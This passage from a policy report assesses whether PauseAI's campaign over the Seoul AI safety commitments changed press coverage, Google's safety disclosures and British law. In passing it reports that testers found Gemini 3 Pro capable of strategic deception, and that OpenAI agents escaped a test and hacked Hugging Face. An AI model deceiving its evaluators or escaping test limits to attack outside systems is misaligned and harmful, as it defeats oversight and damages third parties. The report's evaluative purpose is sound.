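Four later articles give a rough idea of whether the campaigns changed press coverage. Fortune wrote about Grok 4 in July 2025. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. The technology news site Futurism covered the march, as did Tech Newsday in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk* explains the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

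| Article | Subject | Does it mention Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Nolan) | Release of Grok 4 | Yes, as a promise xAI had made |
| Futurism | San Francisco march | No |
| Tech Newsday | San Francisco march | Not in its opening summary |
| Mint | White House accord | Not in its account of the terms |

One in four is a low share, but the sample is very small. It includes no stories about the launches of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether reporters raised the commitments in their coverage of those launches.

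Even the one mention is weak evidence that PauseAI changed press coverage. Nolan published the Grok 4 story 17 days after the demonstration in London and didn't refer to it, though she did cite a scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. She had been citing the Seoul commitments since April, and she wrote or co-wrote all four of the Fortune stories on late or missing safety reports discussed here, so her interest in the subject accounts for much of the attention.

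The march is a poor test because its organisers were asking for a new promise. According to Futurism, they asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to pausing development. Reporters covering that demand had little reason to mention earlier pledges. Tech Newsday also garbled the demand, writing that companies should halt "unless all leading labs agree to pause simultaneously". The organisers presumably wanted each company to agree to pause if the others did.

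The White House accord is the most telling of the four. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, although Nvidia joined only in February 2025, and the accord covers some of the same ground, including the use of outside evaluators. Reporters could naturally have asked whether the companies had kept their earlier promises. Mint described the accord's four layers of controls and noted that it was voluntary, but did not compare it with the Seoul commitments.

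Counting mentions has another drawback that even a much larger sample would not fix. Reporters write about a promise mainly when a company seems to have broken it. TIME noted that OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day of its release, so reporters had no missing document to write about. Fewer mentions of Seoul could mean that reporters had forgotten the commitments, or that companies seemed to be breaking them less often.

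### Who set the agenda?

In Google's case, reporters noticed that the report was missing, asked about government testing and identified the promise Google might have broken before PauseAI published its timeline. The distinction between reporters and activists is not clear-cut, however. Transformer's writer ended the March piece by calling for regulation, and Fortune quoted Bankston, who works for an advocacy group, at length.

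PauseAI's main achievement was to revive an old story. The safety report had come out late in April, and TIME probably would not have returned to it at the end of August without the letter. In the case of xAI's missed deadline, The Midas Project found the story first and reporters followed.

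## Did companies change what they test and publish?

Google now usually publishes safety results on the day it releases a new model, and it has begun to name some of its outside testers. It still doesn't say when they tested its models, and it has set no timetable for future reports. PauseAI's campaign may have helped get the testers named. It deserves less credit for the quicker reports, because they began before the politicians' letter and two of Google's rivals also improved that summer.

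### Google's releases after the protest

PauseAI wanted a definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of outside testers with dates. The table scores Google on these points, using the safety documents it published for each release and, for Gemini 3 Pro, the launch post as well. It includes Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison.

| Release | Days from public access to safety results | Outside testers named? | UK AISI's role and dates given? | "Deployment" defined? |
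|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 22 for the short card, 34 for dangerous-capability results | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 0 | In the launch post, not in the safety report | Role yes, dates no | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update, 12 February 2026 | 7 | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 0 | No | No | No |

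Gemini 4 Argon is too recent to score. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and initially restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

A month after the demonstration and four weeks before the letter, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that works on several lines of reasoning at once before answering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published the same day, reported that the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had reached an early-warning threshold. Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, at which it would significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

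Fifteen experts, seven of them from outside Google, worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated that it was substantially more helpful than web search for some steps. Google released it anyway, with extra filters, monitoring for misuse and the power to close accounts. The public learned the reasons at once, whereas the hacking alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 34 days to come out.

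The outside testing was unfinished, however. Google gave only "interim results" from independent groups on weapons and hacking, and said safety testing for deception was still going on. It compared these groups' work to an external audit but did not name the groups or mention UK AISI.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" on 18 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That spring, Google had explained the lack of a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model "experimental". This time the label did not delay the safety documentation. Google published a separate safety report of more than twenty pages, which The Stack quoted in its coverage of the launch.

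In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind judged the model "acceptable for deployment". The model was a preview, so Google was applying the word "deployment" to a preview, as PauseAI wanted. But this usage doesn't define the term, and Google could use it differently next time.

Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, partly met the demand for names. Google wrote that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It did not say how early the access was or what the institute found. The words "like" and "and more" leave the list open, and the post does not mention the American government, which counts as Google's home government under the Seoul text.

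In the safety report, Google called the testers only "third party evaluator(s)" and summarised their findings by topic. One team sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism. Another found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, though Google's own experts thought this very unlikely to cause severe harm. Google named the testers in a separate document, so readers can't tell who found what. The exception is Panoplia Laboratories, which Google named as running a laboratory trial, but that trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

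External testers evaluated a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that their findings informed its decision on whether the model had reached a critical level, and that the final version was not materially more capable than the one they tested. This sequence fits paragraph I of the Seoul commitments much better than Google's earlier practice did. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside Google can tell whether any external results arrived before the launch.

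### Changes to the tests themselves

Between those two releases, Google also changed what it tests for. Google DeepMind dates version 3.0 of its safety framework to 22 September 2025, a little over three weeks after the letter. By the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google was testing for manipulation, in a study of 610 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot while others read flashcards. It also made its hacking tests harder because it expected the old ones to soon be too easy for its models. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of the 13 new ones, which simulate attacks from start to finish.

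The new framework also changed Google's early-warning threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the old threshold in August. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one in November, although it did better on one published set of biology questions and about as well on another. Google said that the revised threshold was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and that further analysis had shown that the older model was below the critical level.

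Google's change to its threshold may be a sound scientific correction. The old threshold depended heavily on a model's knowledge, and knowledge alone isn't enough to build a weapon. But outsiders can't check Google's judgement, because the company keeps the details of its attack scenarios secret. PauseAI's three demands covered only publication, so Google could have met all three and still changed the threshold.

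Google revised the framework again in April 2026, but issued no press release, although it had issued one for every earlier version. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version an improvement overall, but called its new section on governance thin and said that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little external accountability. The revision came too late to govern any release in the table. A definition of deployment in its glossary would help only if it also covered previews and new modes of existing models.

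### The Deep Think update of February 2026

The seven-day gap in the table comes from a dispute between Google and The Midas Project. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it held back the Deep Think mode from paying subscribers while it took "extra time for safety evaluations". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reported that the results with Deep Think were consistent with those for the ordinary model.

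Gallagher compared the 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, with Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. A fairer comparison is with November's version of Deep Think, which scored 45.1 per cent according to Google's launch post. Even by that comparison, the score nearly doubled in three months.

Google's spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because the update ran on that model. But Google's framework requires a new assessment when performance rises materially, even if the underlying model is the same.

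Google sometimes reuses old results because it assumes that if a model stays below an early-warning threshold, models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level. That might justify reusing results for biological weapons, where Gemini 3 Pro had stayed below the threshold, but not for hacking, where it had already crossed it. Google also says it tests again when it detects a significant jump in capability, and a near-doubled score on a reasoning test looks like one.

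Google published no results to support its second answer, that it had run additional safety evaluations. It did publish a document on the update's benchmark scores, in which it even explained why it had left out some results for a rival's model (Google DeepMind, 2026).

Google's launch material largely supports Gallagher's inference that the Deep Think update was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out a week later. Google said the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Gallagher slightly overstates the change by calling it an entirely new model, because Google says it based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson's first answer was less accurate, because it suggested that nothing important had changed.

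Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also makes Google's second answer more believable. Google reported there that it had run a full evaluation of the new model, "focusing on Deep Think mode", and that the model had reached no critical level. These may well be the additional evaluations the spokesperson meant. Some of the results were news, though:

- On a set of AI research tasks, the model scored 1.27, where 1 matches a human expert's solution. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.04.

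- On three tests of whether a model can work out and exploit details of its own situation, which no earlier model could pass consistently, it succeeded almost every time. It was inconsistent on the others and stayed below the alert threshold.

Subscribers were using the updated mode for a week before any of this was public. Google has not said when it finished the evaluation. If it finished by 12 February, it kept its framework promise and only published late. That still falls short of paragraph VII of the Seoul text, but by much less than in 2025. If it finished during the following week, it released the update before completing a check that its own framework required. Most likely, Google had done at least the main tests and was saving the write-up for the launch of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

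Two Google releases show why PauseAI asked for a definition of deployment. In March 2025 Google had no safety report ready because the model was "experimental", and in February 2026 it pointed to an old report because the update was a mode of an existing model. A rule making a safety report due whenever the public gets a substantially more capable system would have covered both releases.

### Still no timetable

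Google has never promised to publish safety reports on release day, though it usually does. Its old rule was to publish one technical report per model family after general availability. It published the Gemini 3 Pro safety report earlier than that rule required, while the model was still a preview.

Part of the old rule seems to have survived, however. The safety section of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card is short, and Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, but that report describes tests on the earlier model. The new card mentions no outside testers, so readers can't tell whether UK AISI or anyone else outside Google examined Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had disclosed outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier.

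### What else was pushing Google

The campaign was only one of several pressures on Google in 2025, and the order of events matters.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Google promises a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after reporters ask | Press |
| 16 and 28 April | Google publishes the short card, then the longer one | Google's conduct |
| 30 June | PauseAI demonstrates in London | Campaign |
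| 10 July | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Law |
| 1 August | Google publishes a safety report on Deep Think on release day | Google's conduct |
| 2 August | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Law |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes its letter, and Google names testers to TIME | Campaign and press |
| 22 September | Google publishes version 3.0 of its framework | Google's conduct |
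| 29 September | California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier AI | Law |
| 18 November | Google publishes a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro on release day and names testers | Google's conduct |
| 11 December | Google DeepMind and UK AISI announce a wider partnership | Google's conduct |

The campaign can't have caused the Gemini 2.5 Pro reports, because Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", almost three months before PauseAI's demonstration. Reporters may have led Google to publish sooner, but it is just as possible that Google was already preparing the model card.

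Google published the Deep Think card a month after the 30 June demonstration, so the demonstration could have been a cause. But the card describes red-teaming by fifteen experts, outside tests in several fields and a safety case that Google's internal council reviewed before launch, and most of that work was probably under way before the demonstration. The EU's duties, which began to apply the day after Google published the card, are at least as plausible a reason for Google to have had it ready.

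There is better evidence that the law shaped the Gemini 3 Pro report. According to METR, which compares the wording of the laws with the companies' frameworks, signatories of the EU code must define measurable tiers for each "systemic risk". Google's November report refers to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", a phrase absent from the August card, so some of its staff were evidently writing with the European code in mind. The Future of Life Institute also linked the law to what companies publish. Its July 2026 Index noted that Google DeepMind and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

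SB 53 is a less convincing explanation for why Google named the testers, since the company named them in a promotional post. The law also did not prevent the gap in February 2026, six weeks after it took effect.

Google's ties with UK AISI could explain the institute's early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Isaac and Larter (2025) of Google DeepMind wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with the institute to test Google's most capable models since the institute was created in November 2023. Politico reported in 2024 that Google was the only leading developer to give the institute pre-release access. Judging by that history, early access was normal for Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception.

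The December agreement adds joint research on subjects such as monitoring how AI models reason, and commits Google to share models and data for that research. Isaac and Larter did not promise pre-release access to every model or publication of the institute's test dates. Google and the institute were presumably negotiating in the autumn, which would have given Google another reason to treat the institute well in November.

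That leaves Google's naming of its private testers as the most likely effect of the campaign. Google withheld the names in the April card and again on 1 August, then gave them to TIME when asked about the letter. The same three names appeared in the November launch post and the December announcement. A company has little reason to keep a name secret once it has been published, so the first disclosure probably made the later ones easier. Neither law nor competition explains this sequence as well as the campaign does. The change is small, and Google did not repeat it in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

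### OpenAI was late too

One way to judge the campaign is to look at OpenAI, which was also late but faced no protest over the delay. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, but it took 22 days to publish the results.

That delay also mattered, because users had Deep Research for three weeks before they could read a full account of its risks. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that, before safeguards were added, models like Deep Research were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. OpenAI got bad press over the delay but faced no demonstration or parliamentary letter.

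By the end of August 2025, OpenAI was publishing on time again, including for GPT-5, its main release that summer. xAI, which had been later than OpenAI or Google, also began to publish model cards regularly that month. Google's improvement therefore looks like part of a wider trend, and the most obvious thing the three companies had in common was that new laws were approaching.

The comparison is rough because the delay was unusual for OpenAI, and the company may have gone back to its normal practice anyway. The same could be true of Google. Campaigners pick a company when its conduct is unusually bad, so its next release will often look better whether or not anyone protests.

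The campaign also affected OpenAI to some extent. TIME and Fortune both mentioned other companies' lapses in their stories about the letter, and OpenAI could have taken that as a warning. If shaming one company also improves its rivals' conduct, comparing them will make the campaign look less effective than it was.

### Why Google gave way on names

Research on protests and boycotts suggests that Google may have acted on one demand and not the others because that one was easy to act on. Naming three testers in a blog post had almost no downside for the company. A binding timetable could delay products, and a promise to publish on release day would have forced Google either to hold back the February Deep Think update or to publish its results a week earlier, which would have revealed the coming launch of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

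The demand for names also had the firmest basis in the Seoul text. Google could ignore the other two demands without obviously contradicting itself.

Other conditions also worked against the campaign. Shaming seems to work best on companies whose sales or reputation are already slipping, and Google was doing well. By November 2025 the Gemini app had more than 650 million users a month, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the campaign had complained about, had topped LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, for more than six months. Press coverage of the letter was also brief. If the campaign influenced Google through its own staff, nobody at the company seems to have said so publicly.

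### The Safety Index's claim

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey of companies for its scorecard was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half the companies had answered the latest survey, although there had been little or no interest at first, and added, "It shows that they care."

Five of the nine companies answered, so the figure is right, but it shows only that companies care how they look in the Index. Taking part counts towards the grade, so a company can raise its grade without changing any of its safety tests.

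The grades don't show much improvement. Of the eight companies that the institute also graded in December 2025, four received lower grades, three received the same grade and only Meta received a higher one. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added two indicators for 2026, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades. Companies may also have discussed the Index internally and decided to do nothing.

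Tegmark may know more than he told Axios, since people at the companies could have spoken to him privately. But he has an obvious interest in the Index mattering, and he didn't name any company or decision that it had changed.

### What would show that a campaign worked

The most convincing evidence would come from inside a company, such as an email ordering a change because of the letter, or a former employee's account of the meeting where managers discussed it. A lawsuit or parliamentary inquiry could make such evidence public. No such evidence has surfaced about Google.

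It would also be evidence of the campaigners' influence if Google did something that only they had asked for, such as publishing the dates of UK AISI's tests or adopting PauseAI's definition of deployment. Google has done neither. A statistical study like those on boycotts would need dozens of companies and campaigns, and there are too few frontier developers for that.

There is limited evidence that outside pressure led Google to disclose more. After the letter, Google told TIME about UK AISI's late access, and after a second round of questions it told The Midas Project about the extra Deep Think evaluations. Google had not volunteered either piece of information. There is no comparable evidence that any company ran a test, or delayed a release, because of a campaign over the Seoul commitments.

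## Did lawmakers act, and do campaigners still cite the summits?

Britain still has no law that makes AI companies share their safety tests or keep the promises they made at Seoul. MPs asked ministers about Google's conduct before PauseAI's demonstration, but the ministers avoided judging it. The government began moving towards binding rules only in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had hacked outside organisations during tests.

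### What ministers said about Google

On 24 June 2025, six days before the demonstration, an MP asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework. Her reply appears in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records.

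Two more questions followed that day. One asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Clark gave the same answer five days later. The other asked how ministers would get all the signatories to honour their promises. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that she repeated the answer without the praise for Google.

Clark didn't say whether the government had assessed Google at all. The government could easily have said whether UK AISI had received the model before the launch, because the institute is part of the government. The public found out seven weeks later, when Google told TIME. The timing suggests that PauseAI or its supporters prompted the questions, but there is no proof of that.

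Google was later open about Gemini 3, and in January 2026 an MP cited UK AISI's early access to that model when asking whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access. Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister answering such questions, refused to give "a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By May he was willing to say more, and told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including with Anthropic over its Mythos model (Westminster Brief, which also copies parliamentary records).

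In paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, companies promised to explain what part governments play in their testing, but the British government treats that information as confidential. This is awkward for campaigners, because a company that wants to stay silent can cite the government's policy.

### What the letter's signatories did next

PauseAI kept some influence in Parliament after the August letter. On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed MP opened a 90-minute debate on AI safety. He thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare, and urged MPs to read the group's briefing. But nobody in the debate mentioned Seoul or Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

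Ben Lake, who had signed PauseAI UK's letter, went beyond the issue of a late safety report and backed a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until people can understand and control it. He also wanted Britain to bring the United States and China together for a new safety summit, because the later summits had put growth first.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, came closest to raising the original complaint. She said she had put written questions to the government and did not "completely agree" that AI companies were keeping to international agreements. Narayan answered several of her other points but not that one.

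### The law that Labour promised

While campaigning in 2024, Peter Kyle promised to go further than the Seoul text and "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME's story about the letter. He became technology secretary after the election. In January 2025 his department told MPs in a written answer that it would place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul (UK Parliament, 2025). That answer is the clearest link between the summit pledges and a planned British law.

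A month later, TIME noted, reports emerged that ministers had delayed their plans to bring them closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. The official position then weakened gradually:

- On 30 June 2025, the day of PauseAI's demonstration, an MP asked whether the government would make testing before deployment compulsory. Clark replied on 8 July that it "will bring forward AI legislation", as Parallel Parliament records.

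- In October an MP asked a similar question, about what compulsory testing would do to the risks to the public. Narayan began by describing UK AISI's "voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament).

- In the December debate Narayan said that the government does "not speculate on legislation". The Conservative spokesman said the new technology secretary had suggested there would be no general AI law before the next election.

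- In February 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that leading AI companies had "repeatedly made safety pledges they have then failed to keep", and asked when regulation would come. The minister promised to "legislate where necessary" (Westminster Brief (2026)).

The peer's question in Parliament was essentially PauseAI's argument, though it did not mention PauseAI, Google or Seoul. Weeks later, PauseAI complained that there had been "no new legislation, not even a consultation".

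### Why the government moved in late 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient after the incident. Twelve days later Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson as saying "we should not assume" that existing rules would always be enough.

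Narayan went a little further in a speech on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Sixteen companies had promised much the same in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

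Her first point was soon out of date. That month the government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based.

If Parliament passes it, Kyle's promise would be at least partly kept. But a power to inspect wouldn't require companies to hand over every test before release, or give the public anything to read. Some peers wanted more. Lord Tarassenko proposed giving UK AISI powers in law, while the government resisted calls for a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

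Britain has also learned that a company can't always grant access to its models, even if it wants to. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest American models. Shaming Google would not have lifted that block. By October UK AISI was testing the models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

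On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models and of any requirement for safety evidence before release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a release.

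Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. The compact's proposed principles include openness about risks and checks by independent experts (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The Seoul text covered both subjects. For now Burnham is asking companies to be transparent, as ministers did in 2024.

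The August letter doesn't seem to have caused any of this. Onwurah's letter, Tarassenko's amendments and the committee's summary all cite AI agents that broke out of tests, and Burnham was worried about AI systems that could build their successors without human control. Campaigners had argued that voluntary promises would fail, and more politicians now agree, mostly because of these incidents.

### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

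Other governments have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice places similar obligations on companies that sign it, according to Gallagher. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York broadcaster WXXI News.

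The requirement to publish a framework matches the only Seoul promise with a deadline. The requirement to follow that framework is close to paragraph IV but adds a penalty, which under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation.

California also appears to have addressed PauseAI's complaint about late reports. During the Lords exchange in February 2026, a peer said that developers in California must publish a report on a model's intended uses and catastrophic risks before releasing it. If the peer's description is right, a company that released a model and promised the report for later, as Google did in March 2025, would now be breaking the law there. The peer asked whether Britain might introduce the same requirement, and the minister answered with plans for AI skills training and support for small businesses.

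The laws still leave companies a lot of discretion. Gallagher objects that they set few minimum standards for a safety framework, provide no independent check that a company has followed it, and don't stop a company from weakening it.

Laws also give companies a reason to write weaker safety rules, since companies can be punished for breaking them. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it and kept its more detailed safety policy voluntary. xAI's new framework for the law included an excuse for releasing models that fail a benchmark. Under the Seoul commitments alone, a company that broke an ambitious promise faced little more than embarrassment. Campaigners who want promises turned into law therefore risk getting enforceable promises that require very little.

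Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength. He argues that the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know the best standards. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She prefers a system like American financial accounting, in which an expert non-profit body sets the standards and a federal regulator supervises it.

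There is no sign that a campaign over the Seoul pledges contributed to any of these laws. The EU published its code ten days after PauseAI's demonstration, too soon for the protest to have affected it, and California's governor signed SB 53 a month after a letter from British politicians. This doesn't cover groups that lobbied for the bills directly, because they were asking for a law rather than complaining about a broken promise.

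The summit pledges may have mattered more. According to Gallagher, lawmakers had to work with the industry's existing approach, the safety framework, to get anything passed. By the time they wrote the bills, leading companies had already published the documents that the law would require. PauseAI wanted to show lawmakers that voluntary promises fail, but lawmakers seem to have made more use of a promise that companies had kept.

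The American laws might not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. If Congress agreed, campaigners in the United States would again have only voluntary promises to rely on.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's case against OpenAI shows how having a law to cite helps campaigners. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex weeks after SB 53 took effect, without the safeguards that, in Gallagher's reading, its own framework required.

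That might breach paragraph IV of the Seoul text, but nobody has the job of judging whether it does. It could also be illegal under SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks. Gallagher does not say that OpenAI broke the law, but that follows if she has read the framework correctly.

OpenAI's defence that its wording was ambiguous matters more under a law than under a pledge, because a company can hardly have broken a framework that never required the safeguards. A court could decide which reading is right, but only after the model's release. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute beforehand.

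No regulator or court appears to have taken up the case. The maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly trouble OpenAI, which Gallagher reports is valued at $730 billion. The bad publicity from an official finding would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

Gallagher's article also shows the summit pledges moving into the background. She mentions once that the major American companies promised world leaders at Seoul to follow their safety frameworks, then judges each company mainly by the rules it wrote for itself. Those rules are a better standard for this purpose because they contain numbers and conditions that the Seoul text lacks.

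### The marches of 2026

PauseAI UK marched in King's Cross again in February 2026, this time asking the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. Its press release for the march doesn't mention Seoul. A separate group, Stop the AI Race, led by Michaël Trazzi, organised the San Francisco marches. Futurism covered the one in March. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* described the July march, relying on the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* covered September's.

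| March | Attendance | Main demands | Summit pledges cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 30 June 2025 | About 60 | Google keeps its Seoul promises | Yes |
| London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at its peak | Company heads publicly support a pause | Not in PauseAI's press release |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200 | Anthropic's chief executive publicly commits to a pause | Not in Futurism's report |
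| San Francisco, July 2026 | Over 200 | An international agreement to halt the training of more powerful models | Not in Hindustan Times' report |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | Dozens | A pause, a global treaty and a local AI state of emergency | Not in Africanews' report |

Someone may have mentioned Seoul in a speech or on a placard, but it was no longer the reason for marching. The two London events are the best comparison because PauseAI UK organised both. Attendance grew about fivefold in eight months, or more if you accept co-organiser Pull the Plug's claim of 500 for the whole day.

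Pull the Plug campaigns on the harms AI does now, and Transformer found marchers worried about data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work. A wider alliance would probably have drawn a bigger crowd whatever the slogan, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Seoul demand had kept people away.

The San Francisco marches did not grow steadily, even though the news was getting worse. The September march drew only dozens, although it came after the Hugging Face attack. But it was on a Thursday and the one in March was at a weekend, so the drop may be a poor measure of public concern.

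Campaigners are demanding more than they did in 2025, when PauseAI's demonstration asked Google for better documentation, though the crowds have not always grown. In July, Trazzi's group wanted an agreement that would include China and leave existing AI systems in use. By September, marchers were also urging staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits.

### Why campaigners stopped citing Seoul

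PauseAI UK hasn't explained the change, and the simplest explanation is that the group went back to its main aim, a pause.

Campaigners also had little more to gain from pressing Google. Google published its Gemini 3 Pro safety report on release day, which removed their easiest complaint. When a company was accused of breaking the Seoul commitments, ministers had said they expected companies to keep them and taken no other visible action, so repeating the accusation was unlikely to get a better answer.

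Attention also began to shift to risks inside AI companies. PauseAI had complained about what Google told the public when it released a model, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a company's internal testing. The critic of PauseAI's letter had argued in 2025 that most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally, and the Commons committee now lists weak controls on internal use and training among its ten gaps. The Seoul text covers risks during training only "as appropriate", so it is a poor basis for a campaign about AI agents that escape from tests.

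Campaigners' allies in Parliament had become more ambitious too. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Ministers still cited the summits, but mainly as a place for international cooperation. In June a minister listed the "AI summit series" beside the G7 and the United Nations (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

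PauseAI still quotes people's own words back at them. In February it pointed out that Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, and asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. Hassabis's promise is much bigger than the one Google signed at Seoul, but it is much harder for campaigners to hold him to it, since he set no date and can always say that the conditions for a pause haven't been met.

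## Does shaming companies that signed discourage new promises?

A cautious company lawyer might compare Demis Hassabis's loose remark about a pause with the pledge Google signed at Seoul, and advise that a vague statement of goodwill is safer than a written pledge. If enough companies took that advice, campaigns like PauseAI's would leave the public with fewer and weaker promises.

Shaming could discourage new promises because only a company that has made a promise can break it. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul, so nobody can accuse them of breaking the Seoul commitments, however little they publish about safety. Google signed and publishes far more than either, yet it faced a demonstration and a letter from politicians. Precise promises are also riskier, since critics could prove that xAI had broken its rule on honesty only because the rule included a number. Other companies can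 see this and protect themselves by signing nothing or by promising only what they already planned to do.

The reply is that a company gets publicity and a minister's praise from a pledge nobody checks, and gives up nothing. The public therefore loses little if campaigners deter a company from making a promise it never meant to keep. A company that has already signed can't easily back out, because people will ask why. Companies that don't sign can still be criticized on other grounds. DeepSeek, for example, got an F in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute reports that companies with no safety framework gained a little credit for having signed safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic".

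Anthropic's case is the best test so far. The company signed at the Seoul summit, and in February 2026 it took back its promise to stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

### What Anthropic took back

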